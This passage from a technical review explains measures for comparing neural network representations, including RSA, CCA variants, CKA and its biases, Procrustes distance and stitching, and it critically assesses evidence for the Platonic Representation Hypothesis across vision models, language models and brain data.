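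The remaining reply is to draw a weaker conclusion from a match. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* treats the RDM as a summary of a population code, which researchers can use to compare models with brains. On this interpretation, a better match means that a model's geometry is more like the brain's for those stimuli, not that the model uses the same features. Dujmović and colleagues ask for the same restraint, and say that they are criticizing the inferences rather than RSA itself. The weaker conclusion leaves both confounds in the data, but it avoids the mistakes that they can lead to.

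Poor matches should also be interpreted with caution. If a correct model of a brain region must reproduce how the neurons divide up the stimuli, it is reasonable to use RSA to rule out models whose geometry differs from the region's. But if a correct model only has to do the same job equally well, it can fail this test, as the four-neuron example shows.

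## The same network trained twice: comparing layers by their activity

Two copies of one artificial network are easier to compare than a network and a brain, because a researcher can give both copies the same inputs, record every unit, and ignore noise. The copies can still differ because each starts training from different random weights. Even if both are equally accurate, unit 12 in one copy usually doesn't correspond to unit 12 in the other. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the network's output, so nothing in training fixes which unit does what. The two copies may also spread the same information over their units in different ways, in which case reordering the units would not make them match.

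Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell appear to have been the first to solve this problem for artificial networks by comparing distances between activity patterns. They published the method in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) and expanded it in a journal article in 2000. They were answering the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who had argued that one cannot tell whether two networks represent things in the same way without first knowing that the dimensions of their activity spaces have the same meaning. Laakso and Cottrell replied that the dimensions need not match, or even be equal in number, because it is enough to compute the distance between every pair of patterns in each network and correlate the two lists of distances. This method is now called RSA, a name it got in 2008.

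Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with three hidden units to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received measurements of the light from each sample in one of four encodings. They trained five networks per encoding, each from different random weights. Among networks with the same encoding, the distances between activity patterns in the hidden layer always correlated above 0.87. Across three of the encodings, the correlations were above 0.8.

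Some of this agreement may have come from the inputs, because the distances between samples in those three encodings were already correlated at about 0.6 or more. The fourth encoding was little more than each sample's position in a list sorted by colour, and its distances were almost unrelated to those in the other three. Networks trained on it matched the other networks somewhat less well. All the networks also learned the same five labels, which encourages samples of the same colour to cluster.

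### Canonical correlation analysis

When researchers began comparing the layers of deep networks in the 2010s, many used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) instead of distances. CCA finds a weighted sum of the first layer's units and a weighted sum of the second layer's units that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds more pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many pairs as units in the smaller layer. The score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares.

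CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear change to a layer, meaning any mixing and rescaling of its units that another linear change could undo. A good argument for this invariance is that the next layer's weights can compensate for such a change. Let X be the table of activities, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let W be the next layer's table of weights. The next layer begins by computing XW. If X is replaced with XA, where A is invertible, and W with A⁻¹W, the next layer computes XAA⁻¹W, which equals XW, so the network works as before.

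The invariance becomes a problem when a layer has many units and the researcher uses few inputs. The invented activities below are centred, which means that each unit's activity averages zero over the inputs.

| Input | Network A, only unit | Network B, unit 1 | Network B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Car | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Unit 1 of network B matches network A's unit perfectly, so the canonical correlation is 1. But it would be 1 whatever the activities of network A's unit were, because a weighted sum of network B's two units can produce any three values that add up to zero. For example, −2 times unit 1 plus 7 times unit 2 gives 5, −9 and 4. We therefore can't learn anything about network A from the score.

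Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that every measure with this invariance has the same problem. Suppose X and Y each have as many units as inputs and neither has redundant rows. Then A = X⁻¹Y is an invertible change that turns X into Y, so a measure that ignores such changes must treat X and Y as the same, even if one is random numbers. The proof extends to layers with more units than inputs. This is a practical limitation because some layers of image networks have more units than there are training images.

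Kornblith and colleagues also object that CCA ignores how much activity varies along each direction. It gives the same score to two networks that match only in their highest-variance directions as to two that match only in their lowest. They argue that variance matters because networks trained from different starting weights tend to share their high-variance directions, and because training is faster along directions in which the input varies more.

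Two variants of CCA are meant to fix this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the directions in which activity varies least, typically keeping enough directions to account for 99% of the variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of one layer's activity.

### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a measure with fewer invariances, centred kernel alignment (CKA). For centred activities X and Y, its linear form is

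CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. YᵀX contains the inner product of every unit in one layer with every unit in the other. The score runs from 0 to 1. It does not change if the researcher rotates a layer's activity space or multiplies all of its activities by the same number, but it does change if some directions are stretched more than others.

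The formula compares units with units, yet it gives the same result as comparing inputs with inputs. Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. These are tables of inner products between activity patterns, like G in RSA, with a row and a column for each input. The numerator can be rearranged:

‖YᵀX‖² = trace(XXᵀYYᵀ) = sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ over all i and j

where the trace is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. Also, ‖XᵀX‖ = ‖K‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ = ‖L‖. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity of K and L, with each table treated as one long list of numbers. Ordinary RSA correlates distances where CKA compares inner products, but both ask whether the same pairs of inputs are alike in the two systems.

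For the two small networks, the tables are:

| | K: dog | K: cat | K: car | L: dog | L: cat | L: car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Car | −2 | −2 | 4 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

Multiplying the matching entries of K and L and adding the products gives 36. The squared entries of K add up to 36 and those of L to 40, so CKA = 36 / (6 × √40) = 0.95. If network A's unit instead had the activities 1, −1 and 0, so that it distinguished the dog from the cat and nothing else, CKA would fall to 0.32. CCA would give 1 in both cases.

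### The layer-matching test

To compare the measures, Kornblith and colleagues needed a test with a known answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network on CIFAR-10, each from different random weights. They then used each measure to find, for every layer in one copy, the most similar layer in another. They reasoned that a good measure should pick the layer at the same depth. They left out the final layer, so guessing among the other nine would be right about 11% of the time.

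| Measure | Correct layer chosen |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Numerator of linear CKA alone | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

CKA also has nonlinear forms, which replace the inner product with another measure of similarity. A common choice is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two patterns. A small σ makes the score depend mostly on which inputs are close neighbours. These versions scored between 80.6%, with the smallest σ, and 99.3%.

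This result did much to make CKA the standard way of comparing layers, but CKA did not have a large advantage in every type of network. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test with ten Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to translate English into German. They used 75,804 word pieces as inputs, far more than the number of units in a layer, and every measure did much better than chance. Linear CKA was right 74% to 96% of the time and mean squared CCA 88% to 95%, depending on where in each layer they recorded the activity.

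CKA also helped find layers that do little. When Kornblith and colleagues made an image network eight times deeper, its accuracy fell, and CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. They checked this by training a decoder on each layer, and the decoders' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

### How CKA can mislead

CKA depends mainly on the directions along which activity varies most. If the two layers vary along the same directions, with variances λ₁, λ₂, … in one and μ₁, μ₂, … in the other, then

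CKA = (λ₁μ₁ + λ₂μ₂ + …) / √((λ₁² + λ₂² + …)(μ₁² + μ₂² + …))

In network B, the variance of unit 1 is three times that of unit 2, so unit 1 contributes nine times as much to the sum of squares. This is why CKA was 0.95 even though network A cannot distinguish a dog from a cat.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same effect in BERT, a language model. They removed directions from its last layer, starting with the weakest, and trained a decoder to tell positive from negative film reviews using what was left. They had to remove 97% of the directions before CKA measured a larger difference than it did between copies of BERT trained from different starting weights. By then the decoder's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%).

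PWCCA was more sensitive and passed the yardstick after about 55% of the directions had been removed, when accuracy was 75%. But it had the opposite weakness, scoring layer 7 of one copy as less similar to layer 7 of another copy than to any other layer of the same copy.

A third measure, the Procrustes distance, fell between the other two. It rotates or reflects one set of patterns to match the other as closely as possible, then sums the remaining squared distances. It passed the yardstick at about 85%, when the decoder's accuracy was 70%. When the two layers vary along the same directions, the Procrustes distance depends on the differences between their standard deviations, whereas CKA depends on products of their variances. Weak directions therefore count for more in the Procrustes distance than in CKA.

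Strong directions of activity that a network does not need can also hide its similarity to another network. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted to train networks that solved a task differently from an earlier network, so they penalised similarity to it. They point out that penalising CKA or RSA would not have worked, because the new network could keep the old solution in a few dimensions and bring either score close to zero by adding large amounts of irrelevant activity. They therefore penalised how well a linear regression could predict the old network's activity from the new network's, because extra activity cannot make that prediction worse.

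Another weakness is that a few inputs can determine the score. When each network has a single unit, linear CKA is the squared Pearson correlation, which is sensitive to outliers. Suppose the unit's activity is 1 for five cats and −1 for five vans in both networks, so CKA is 1. If its activity for one cat rises to 11 in the second network, CKA falls to 0.33, but a decoder with a threshold of 0 still classifies all ten pictures correctly. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that moving a subset of the patterns can have this effect in real networks. In many cases they could easily change CKA without much changing what the network did.

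The standard formula also gives scores that are too high when there are few inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation for two layers of unrelated random numbers, with p₁ and p₂ units and n inputs. It simplifies to

CKA ≈ √(p₁ / (p₁ + n + 1)) × √(p₂ / (p₂ + n + 1))

For two random layers of 10,000 units and 100 inputs, the similarity score is 0.99. Even with 10,000 inputs it is 0.50. The scores are this high because of the diagonals of K and L, where each entry is a pattern's inner product with itself. These entries are always positive and grow with the number of units. With many units and few inputs, they outweigh the other entries, and any two tables with large diagonals look alike. The activity of real layers is usually concentrated in fewer directions than random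 numbers, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

Kornblith and colleagues updated their paper with a debiased version of CKA that corrects for this. Like a cross-validated distance, it can be negative, and it averages about zero for unrelated data.

Murphy and colleagues showed how much the correction matters by comparing two image networks with brain recordings from people who looked at the same photographs. Standard CKA was high even when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. With real data from the primary visual cortex, it rose from early layers to late ones, but it also rose when they shuffled the photographs so that they no longer matched the brain responses. Debiased CKA was zero for the random and shuffled data. For the correctly ordered data, it showed a small similarity in brain scans and none in magnetic recordings from outside the head. Standard CKA could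 therefore have led researchers to report a match, and a trend across layers, that came mostly from the sizes of the tables.

A score can still vary from sample to sample after the bias is removed. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) measured how much CKA between vision models varied across random samples of photographs. Linear CKA was stable with 10,000 photographs, while a version that depended mainly on close neighbours still varied slightly more, even with 30,000.

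### Do the scores track behaviour?

The layer-matching test relies on the intuition that layers at the same depth are alike. Ding and colleagues instead relied on measured accuracy. From a set of networks or layers, they chose the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. For each of the others, they computed its dissimilarity to the reference and the difference in accuracy. A good dissimilarity measure should give a high rank correlation between the two. The table shows some of their results.

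| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and starting weights, BERT | Film reviews, with a decoder | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Directions removed and starting weights, BERT | Film reviews, with a decoder | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Randomness in final training, BERT | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Randomness in all training, BERT | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
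| Randomness in all training, BERT | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Starting weights, image network | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computable |

CKA was best when the main difference was depth and worst when the researchers removed weak directions. Procrustes was the best measure or close to it in each of the first three rows.

The third row weakens the case for the layer-matching test. Those 100 copies of BERT did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from zero to nearly 60%. All three measures partly tracked these differences, even though the researchers computed the measures from ordinary sentences only. Copies trained from different random choices can therefore differ in ways that matter, and a measure should not score worse for detecting those differences.

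No measure was much use in the last three rows. Ding and colleagues suggest that the networks may have differed too little in accuracy for any measure to detect the difference. Their method also reduces behaviour to one number, so two networks that are equally accurate but make different mistakes count as behaving identically. Many other measures exist besides these three. As *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* reports, a 2023 survey by Max Klabunde and colleagues catalogues more than thirty, and researchers have not agreed on what would make one better than another.

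### What a score implies about decoders

The link between linear CKA scores and the average agreement of linear decoders takes only a few steps to derive. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* derives the link for several other measures in the same way.

Let z be a decoding target, a list with one value for each input. A simple linear decoder weights each unit in proportion to its covariance with the target, so its weights are Xᵀz and its outputs for all the inputs are XXᵀz, or Kz. The same decoder trained on the other network outputs Lz. Multiplying the two outputs for each input and summing the products gives zᵀKLz, which is large when the decoders agree. If the target values are random, independent between inputs and equally variable, the average of zᵀKLz is the sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, which is the numerator of CKA. The denominator scales the result so that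 two identical networks score 1.

In the example with the dog, the cat and the car, the target (1, 1, −2) separates animals from cars. Both networks' decoders output (6, 6, −12), so they agree completely. For the target (1, −1, 0), which separates the dog from the cat, network A's decoder outputs only zeros and network B's outputs (2, −2, 0). The CKA of 0.95 averages over both distinctions, although the decoders agree only on the first.

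The same derivation shows how CKA differs from CCA. The decoder behind CKA is optimized with a penalty on large weights, so amplifying a weak direction increases the penalty. The decoder behind CCA is penalized for large outputs instead and can use weights of any size, so weak directions count as much as strong ones. Which decoder is more realistic depends on the system that reads the activity. Large weights also amplify noise, which matters in a brain but hardly at all in an artificial network.

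The Procrustes distance is stricter than CKA. When the activities are scaled appropriately, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the decoders agree closely on average. The decoders may still agree well on average when the distance is large, if the differences between the networks are spread over many directions.

These are averages over random targets, but most researchers care about a few particular ones. They can compute zᵀKLz for those targets directly. They can also find the target on which the decoders agree least, which an average would not reveal.

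### Usable information

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) extends this approach from linear decoders to any family of decoders. A representation's usable information about a target is how much it improves the best prediction a decoder from the chosen family can make. Information that only a more complex decoder could extract does not count. Two representations can therefore be similar for one family and different for another.

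They measure similarity by trying to reconstruct each layer's activity from the other's, using only transformations from the chosen family. They compute the share of variance recovered in each direction and use the lower value as the score. In the small example, a linear map recovers all of network A from network B but only 75% of B from A, because unit 2 is missing from A, so the score is 0.75. Taking the lower value prevents a layer from matching another just because it contains all of the other's activity and much more.

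Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. The score rose for every pair as they allowed more transformations, from rotations alone, to rotations with overall scaling, to any linear map with a constant added. They then compared older measures with the score for rotations and scaling, the changes that CKA ignores. In fully connected networks, that score accounted for 94% of the variance in CKA, 91% in RSA and 65% in SVCCA. This is good evidence that CKA and RSA measure something close to reconstruction by rotation and scaling, at least in simple networks. The study did not include Transformers or language models.

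They also used stitching to measure whether one network can use another's activity. In this method, a researcher feeds the output of one network's early layers into another's late layers through a small trained layer, then compares the accuracy with that of the second network on its own. The result often depended on the direction. A layer can always be stitched forwards to the next layer, because the network already contains the required transformation, but stitching backwards may be impossible if the later layer has discarded information.

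A connecting layer trained only for accuracy may learn to send the second network patterns that produce the right answers but that the second network would never have produced itself. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) therefore compares this method with training the layer to reproduce the second network's own patterns.

When reconstruction was nearly perfect, stitching almost always kept at least 95% of the accuracy. But stitching often worked well even when reconstruction was poor. Almudévar and Ortega conclude that similar representations are sufficient but not necessary for similar function, because two networks can keep the same information about the task while keeping different information about everything else. This is easier when the task is less detailed. With the same layers, stitching preserved more accuracy for sorting photographs into 20 broad classes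 than into 100 narrow ones.

Their proof that similarity is sufficient applies to perfect reconstruction. With a score of 0.95, a low-variance feature can still be missing entirely, as the experiments with BERT show. Inferring similar behaviour from a high score is probably safer on the task the networks were trained on, since training tends to make the relevant features strong.

### Choosing an invariance

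No measure is best for every purpose, because each treats different changes as irrelevant. Researchers should choose one based on what they want to know.

| Question | Changes to ignore | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Do the networks have matching units? | Reordering of units | Correlation between paired units |
| Do they arrange the inputs in the same way, including how strongly they separate them? | Rotation, reflection and overall scale | Procrustes distance, or debiased CKA if weak directions are unimportant |
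| Do they contain the same linearly decodable information? | Any invertible linear change | CCA, or regression in both directions, tested on new inputs |
| Does one contain everything in the other? | Any linear change to the first | Regression from the first to the second |
| Can one network use the other's activity for a task? | Whatever the connecting layer can undo | Stitching, in both directions |

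A measure that ignores too many kinds of change in a layer's activity becomes useless for comparing layers. Mutual information is the extreme case, because it stays the same under any invertible transformation. It therefore counts two layers as equivalent if both keep every input distinct, even if one has sorted the inputs into clear categories and the other has hardly processed them. CCA has nearly the same problem when units outnumber inputs, so it needs many more inputs than units. Standard CKA also needs many more inputs than units, or else the debiased formula and a shuffled control.

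For questions about a particular distinction, the relevant entries of K are often more useful than an overall score. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks of nearly identical design to navigate a maze. One learned to estimate the future reward of each action, and the other learned directly which action to choose. Both solved the maze. They then compared the average similarity of the networks' activity patterns for selected pairs of positions. The first network had similar patterns for positions equivalent by the maze's symmetry, and the second had similar patterns for positions that called for the same move. A low overall score would have shown that the networks differed, but not that each grouped positions by what it was trained to learn.

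## Vision models and language models: the claim of a shared geometry

A vision model processes images and a language model processes text, so a researcher cannot give both the same inputs. Instead, the researcher can give the vision model a photograph of each scene and the language model the photograph's caption. Each scene then has a row in both tables of activity, and the researcher can compare the distances between rows as before.

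In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that these distances are becoming more alike across networks, even those trained on different data, for different objectives and on different kinds of input. They think the networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. In the analogy, images and text are the shadows, and a large enough model trained on either should recover the structure of the world that produced them. The hypothesis describes a trend, so it does not require any two current models to match exactly.

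### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. A network that only has to tell day from night can ignore most of a photograph, but one that must also name the objects and judge their positions cannot. Second, if some representation is best for a training objective, a larger network is more likely to get close to it, whatever its design. Third, training tends to favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to be stronger in larger networks.

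These reasons do not explain why a network trained on images should agree with one trained on words. For that, Huh and colleagues offer a mathematical argument about an idealised world, which consists of a series of events. Some networks learn by distinguishing pairs of things that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. In the ideal case, such a network gives two things, a and b, activity patterns f(a) and f(b) with the inner product

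f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If each of them occurs 10% of the time and they occur together 5% of the time, the ratio is 5 and its natural logarithm is 1.6. If they occur together only as often as chance predicts, the logarithm is zero.

If every event has exactly one image and exactly one description, the probabilities are the same for images as for descriptions. The two networks therefore have the same inner products, up to a constant, and so the same distances.

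Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real images and captions do not correspond one to one. No sentence conveys everything about watching a solar eclipse, and a belief in freedom of speech is hard to photograph. They suggest that models' representations can match only as far as their inputs share information.

### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, but it showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They considered it too strict for their purpose because it depends partly on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They instead used a mutual nearest-neighbour score, which depends only on which items are close together.

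The invented example below has five items and two models with one unit each. For each item, the researcher finds the k closest other items in each model (here k = 2) and counts how many appear in both sets.

| Item | Vision unit | Language unit | Closest in vision model | Closest in language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 |
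| Horse | 3 | 5 | dog, cat | van, boat | 0 |
| Van | 7 | 7 | horse, boat | boat, horse | 2 |
| Boat | 12 | 8 | van, horse | van, horse | 2 |

The models share 8 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.8. The van's neighbours count as a full match even though the closest is the horse in one model and the boat in the other, because order and distance do not count. Each item has only four possible neighbours, so two unrelated models would score 0.5 on average, which makes 0.8 less impressive than it looks.

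The main experiment used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, and set k = 10. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models' training tasks included classifying photographs, filling in missing parts of images and, for a model called CLIP, matching images with captions. For each pair of models, the researchers compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

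The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also matched the language models more closely. CLIP matched them more closely than vision models trained without captions, as one would expect, but its match weakened after further training to classify photographs.

The highest score was only 0.16, which means that an item's ten nearest images and ten nearest captions had 1.6 items in common on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance for unrelated models. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap from full agreement was noise or a real difference.

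### What recalibration removes

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that model size alone can raise similarity scores. Larger models have wider layers, which inflate CKA when there are few inputs. They also have more layers, so the highest score is picked from more pairs of layers. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 50.

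To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times and found the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded. If s is the original score, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125, while a perfect score remains 1.

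Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, tested on the original images and captions, calibration reduced CKA's correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. After calibration, CKA also no longer rose systematically with model size. The nearest-neighbour score kept its correlation of about 0.85.

The main evidence from 2024 therefore still holds, but it supports a narrower claim. A version of CKA that depends mostly on short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models match in which items are close together but not in how close they are. Gröger and colleagues call this claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and say that it "refines rather than refutes" the original. It is still substantially weaker than the original, because Huh and colleagues had written that models "measure distance between datapoints in a more and more alike way".

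*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement extends beyond close neighbours. Unlike the nearest-neighbour score, CKA covers all the items and depends on distances, so the paper introduces a measure that covers all the items but ignores distances. The measure connects the items in each model with links of the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that both models share. In the five-item example, both models link cat to dog, dog to horse, horse to van and van to boat, so they agree completely, even though the links have lengths 1, 2, 4 and 5 in the vision model and 1, 4, 2 and 1 in the language model.

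On the same 204 pairs of models, this score also rose with model size after calibration. You and colleagues then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed between the two models. In one setting, a link that was 20% longer in one model than in the other, after rescaling, kept 16% of its credit. The new score fell to 35% of its earlier value in that setting, and the nearest-neighbour score fell to 39%. Some fall is inevitable with a stricter test, but the increase with model size also flattened.

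### Larger sets and better captions

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the nearest 1%. In a set this small, the closest match for a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore searched much larger sets. There, the closest match may be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same model of car for a language model. The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets.

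When Koepke and colleagues increased k, the number of neighbours counted, with the size of the set so that it always covered the nearest 1% of items, agreement between vision and language stayed about the same. The two kinds of model therefore share a broad arrangement of the items. This also limits the recalibrated results, since both teams counted neighbours among the original 1,024 items.

The trend with ability is less certain for newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original images and found that, among recent ones, those better at reasoning and general knowledge no longer agreed more with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think that poor captions hid the trend. Across 21 language models, scores on a test of general knowledge correlated with agreement with vision models at 0.46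 using the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 using detailed captions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model had shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone does not explain the difference. Even with the detailed captions, ability at mathematics problems did not correlate significantly with agreement.

Better captions also raised the scores to more than 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Some pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored higher than CLIP's image and text parts, although CLIP had learned to place each image near its caption. Sharing neighbours is evidently different from being able to match an image with its caption.

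A caption is also a noisy observation, much like a single brain scan, because two people will describe the same photograph differently. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, used several captions of each scene to estimate this noise:

observed CKA = corrected CKA × image reliability × text reliability

Each reliability lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when a model produces similar patterns for different observations of the same scene. With single captions, a sentence model with 22 million parameters (adjustable numbers) matched a vision model more closely than any of the language models with 7 billion did. After correction, it scored lower than the Pythia family of language models on one of the two datasets. Some differences in raw scores therefore reflect how sensitive a model is to wording.

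Neither noise nor missing detail seems to explain the whole gap. Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to write captions of up to 500 words, and the benefit of longer captions levelled off between 100 and 250 words. Agreement between vision and language models, measured by RSA, was then only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. They conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. This conclusion is complicated by their result within single categories, where only details differ. There, agreement was 77–85% of the level for vision models, higher than for all the images together.

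### Matching images and words without pairs

If a vision model and a language model had similar enough geometries, a researcher could match images to words using only the distances between patterns within each model. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this with ten categories, such as cats, ships and aeroplanes. They averaged a vision model's patterns over many photographs of each category, and a language model's patterns over several phrases that named it. They then searched the 3,628,800 possible pairings of these averages for the one that made the two tables of distances most alike.

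The best vision model, DINOv2, had learned from images without labels or captions. The search matched 80% of its categories to the right word on CIFAR-10 with one language model, and 100% on a similar set of photographs with another. Guessing would get 10% right. This is good evidence of a shared arrangement, because the search had no access to the right answers.

The method does not yet work for arbitrary categories. Accuracy fell as Schnaus and colleagues added more categories, even though they had used the correct pairs to select sets of categories on which the models already agreed. Averaging over many photographs also removes most of the detail on which vision and language models might differ. When they grouped unlabelled photographs automatically and matched the groups to words, they classified at most 51% of the photographs correctly.

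The five-item example shows how matching can fail even when most neighbours agree. For the correct pairing, the squared differences between the two models' distances add up to 96. If the cat image goes with the boat caption, the dog with the van, the van with the dog and the boat with the cat, the sum is 64. A search for the smallest sum would therefore reject the correct pairing.

Matching works better between two models that both process text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that learns to translate one text model's patterns into another's without paired examples. In 99% of cases for one pair of models, the correct text's pattern was the closest of about 8,000 candidates to the translated one.

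### Human judgements of similarity

Huh and colleagues expected the convergence to include brains, although vision models have stopped becoming more like the visual cortex as they improve. People's judgements of similarity are another way to test the idea. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked models that accept both images and text to rate the visual similarity of every pair of 360 rock photographs (64,620 pairs) from 1 to 9. They then placed the rocks in an eight-dimensional space, with rocks rated as more similar closer together, and rotated and stretched this space to fit one derived from people's ratings.

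The dimensions matched well for most properties. For GPT-4o, the correlation with the human dimension was 0.93 for lightness, 0.86 for grain size and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for hue. The hue correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers allowed the model's space ten dimensions, so GPT-4o's ratings did contain information about hue.

Sanders and colleagues also used the spaces to predict how people would classify 120 rocks after learning to sort them into ten categories. Spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's choices better than the space from human ratings. The researchers suggest that the models capture a less noisy version of human perception, which is plausible because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings. But the study is weak evidence that separately trained networks converge on human perception. It compared the models' answers rather than their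 internal activity, and the models had learned from large amounts of text in which people describe what they see.

### Who did what to whom

Sentences are a harder test because the same words can describe different events. For *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Other sentences changed a few words or swapped the roles, so that the director might bring the equipment to the cameraman. The researchers used RSA to compare patterns in the brain's language regions with several models of meaning. The table covers only the 918 pairs of sentences that shared many of their words.

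| Model of meaning | Correlation with the brain |
|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Transformer language models, average of five | −0.045 |
| Separate word meanings for each role, such as who acted | 0.070 |
| Graph of the relations between words | 0.047 |

Across all 5,778 sentence pairs, every model had a positive correlation, and the transformers did no better than averaging the word meanings. Most pairs differ in their words, so a model can do fairly well without representing who did what to whom. Without the controlled sentences, a researcher might have concluded that transformers and brains represent sentences alike.

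The two models with explicit roles fitted the brain best because they treated sentences with swapped roles as less alike, but their correlations were still very small. People's ratings of sentence similarity had a correlation close to zero with the brain patterns, so the scans may not be a good measure of meaning as people understand it. One reviewer of *When word order matters* noted that transformers may encode sentence structure in a form that RSA does not reveal. The result shows that the overall distances between sentences differ between language models and the brain, but a language model could still encode the roles and use them.

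### Carrying an interpretation from one model to another

Suppose a researcher has found a direction in one model's activity that separates animals from vehicles, and has shown by intervention that the model uses it. The same interpretation may not apply to a second model, even if its geometry is similar.

A nearest-neighbour score is too weak to justify this. In the five-item example, the vision model groups the horse with the cat and the dog, but the language model groups it with the van and the boat, despite a score of 0.8. Even identical distances would not show which direction in the second model corresponds to a given direction in the first, because rotating the activity doesn't change the distances. The researcher has to fit a map between the models using inputs that both have processed. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes using affine maps, which are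 linear maps with a constant added, to carry directions from small language models to large ones. It also mentions another study in which affine maps gave mixed or negative results.

Finding similar geometry in two models cannot correct a mistaken interpretation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures based on covariance cannot determine what a pattern is about. If a direction that seems to represent animals really represents "animal or soft toy", a second model may have the same direction, and the researcher will misinterpret it in the same way.

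Convergence makes it reasonable to look in a second model for a direction found in the first. The search is more likely to succeed for broad categories in two models of the same kind than for fine details or between a vision model and a language model. The researcher still has to test the direction on new inputs in the second model, then change the activity along it and see whether the output changes as predicted.

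## Single units or directions: where features lie in a population

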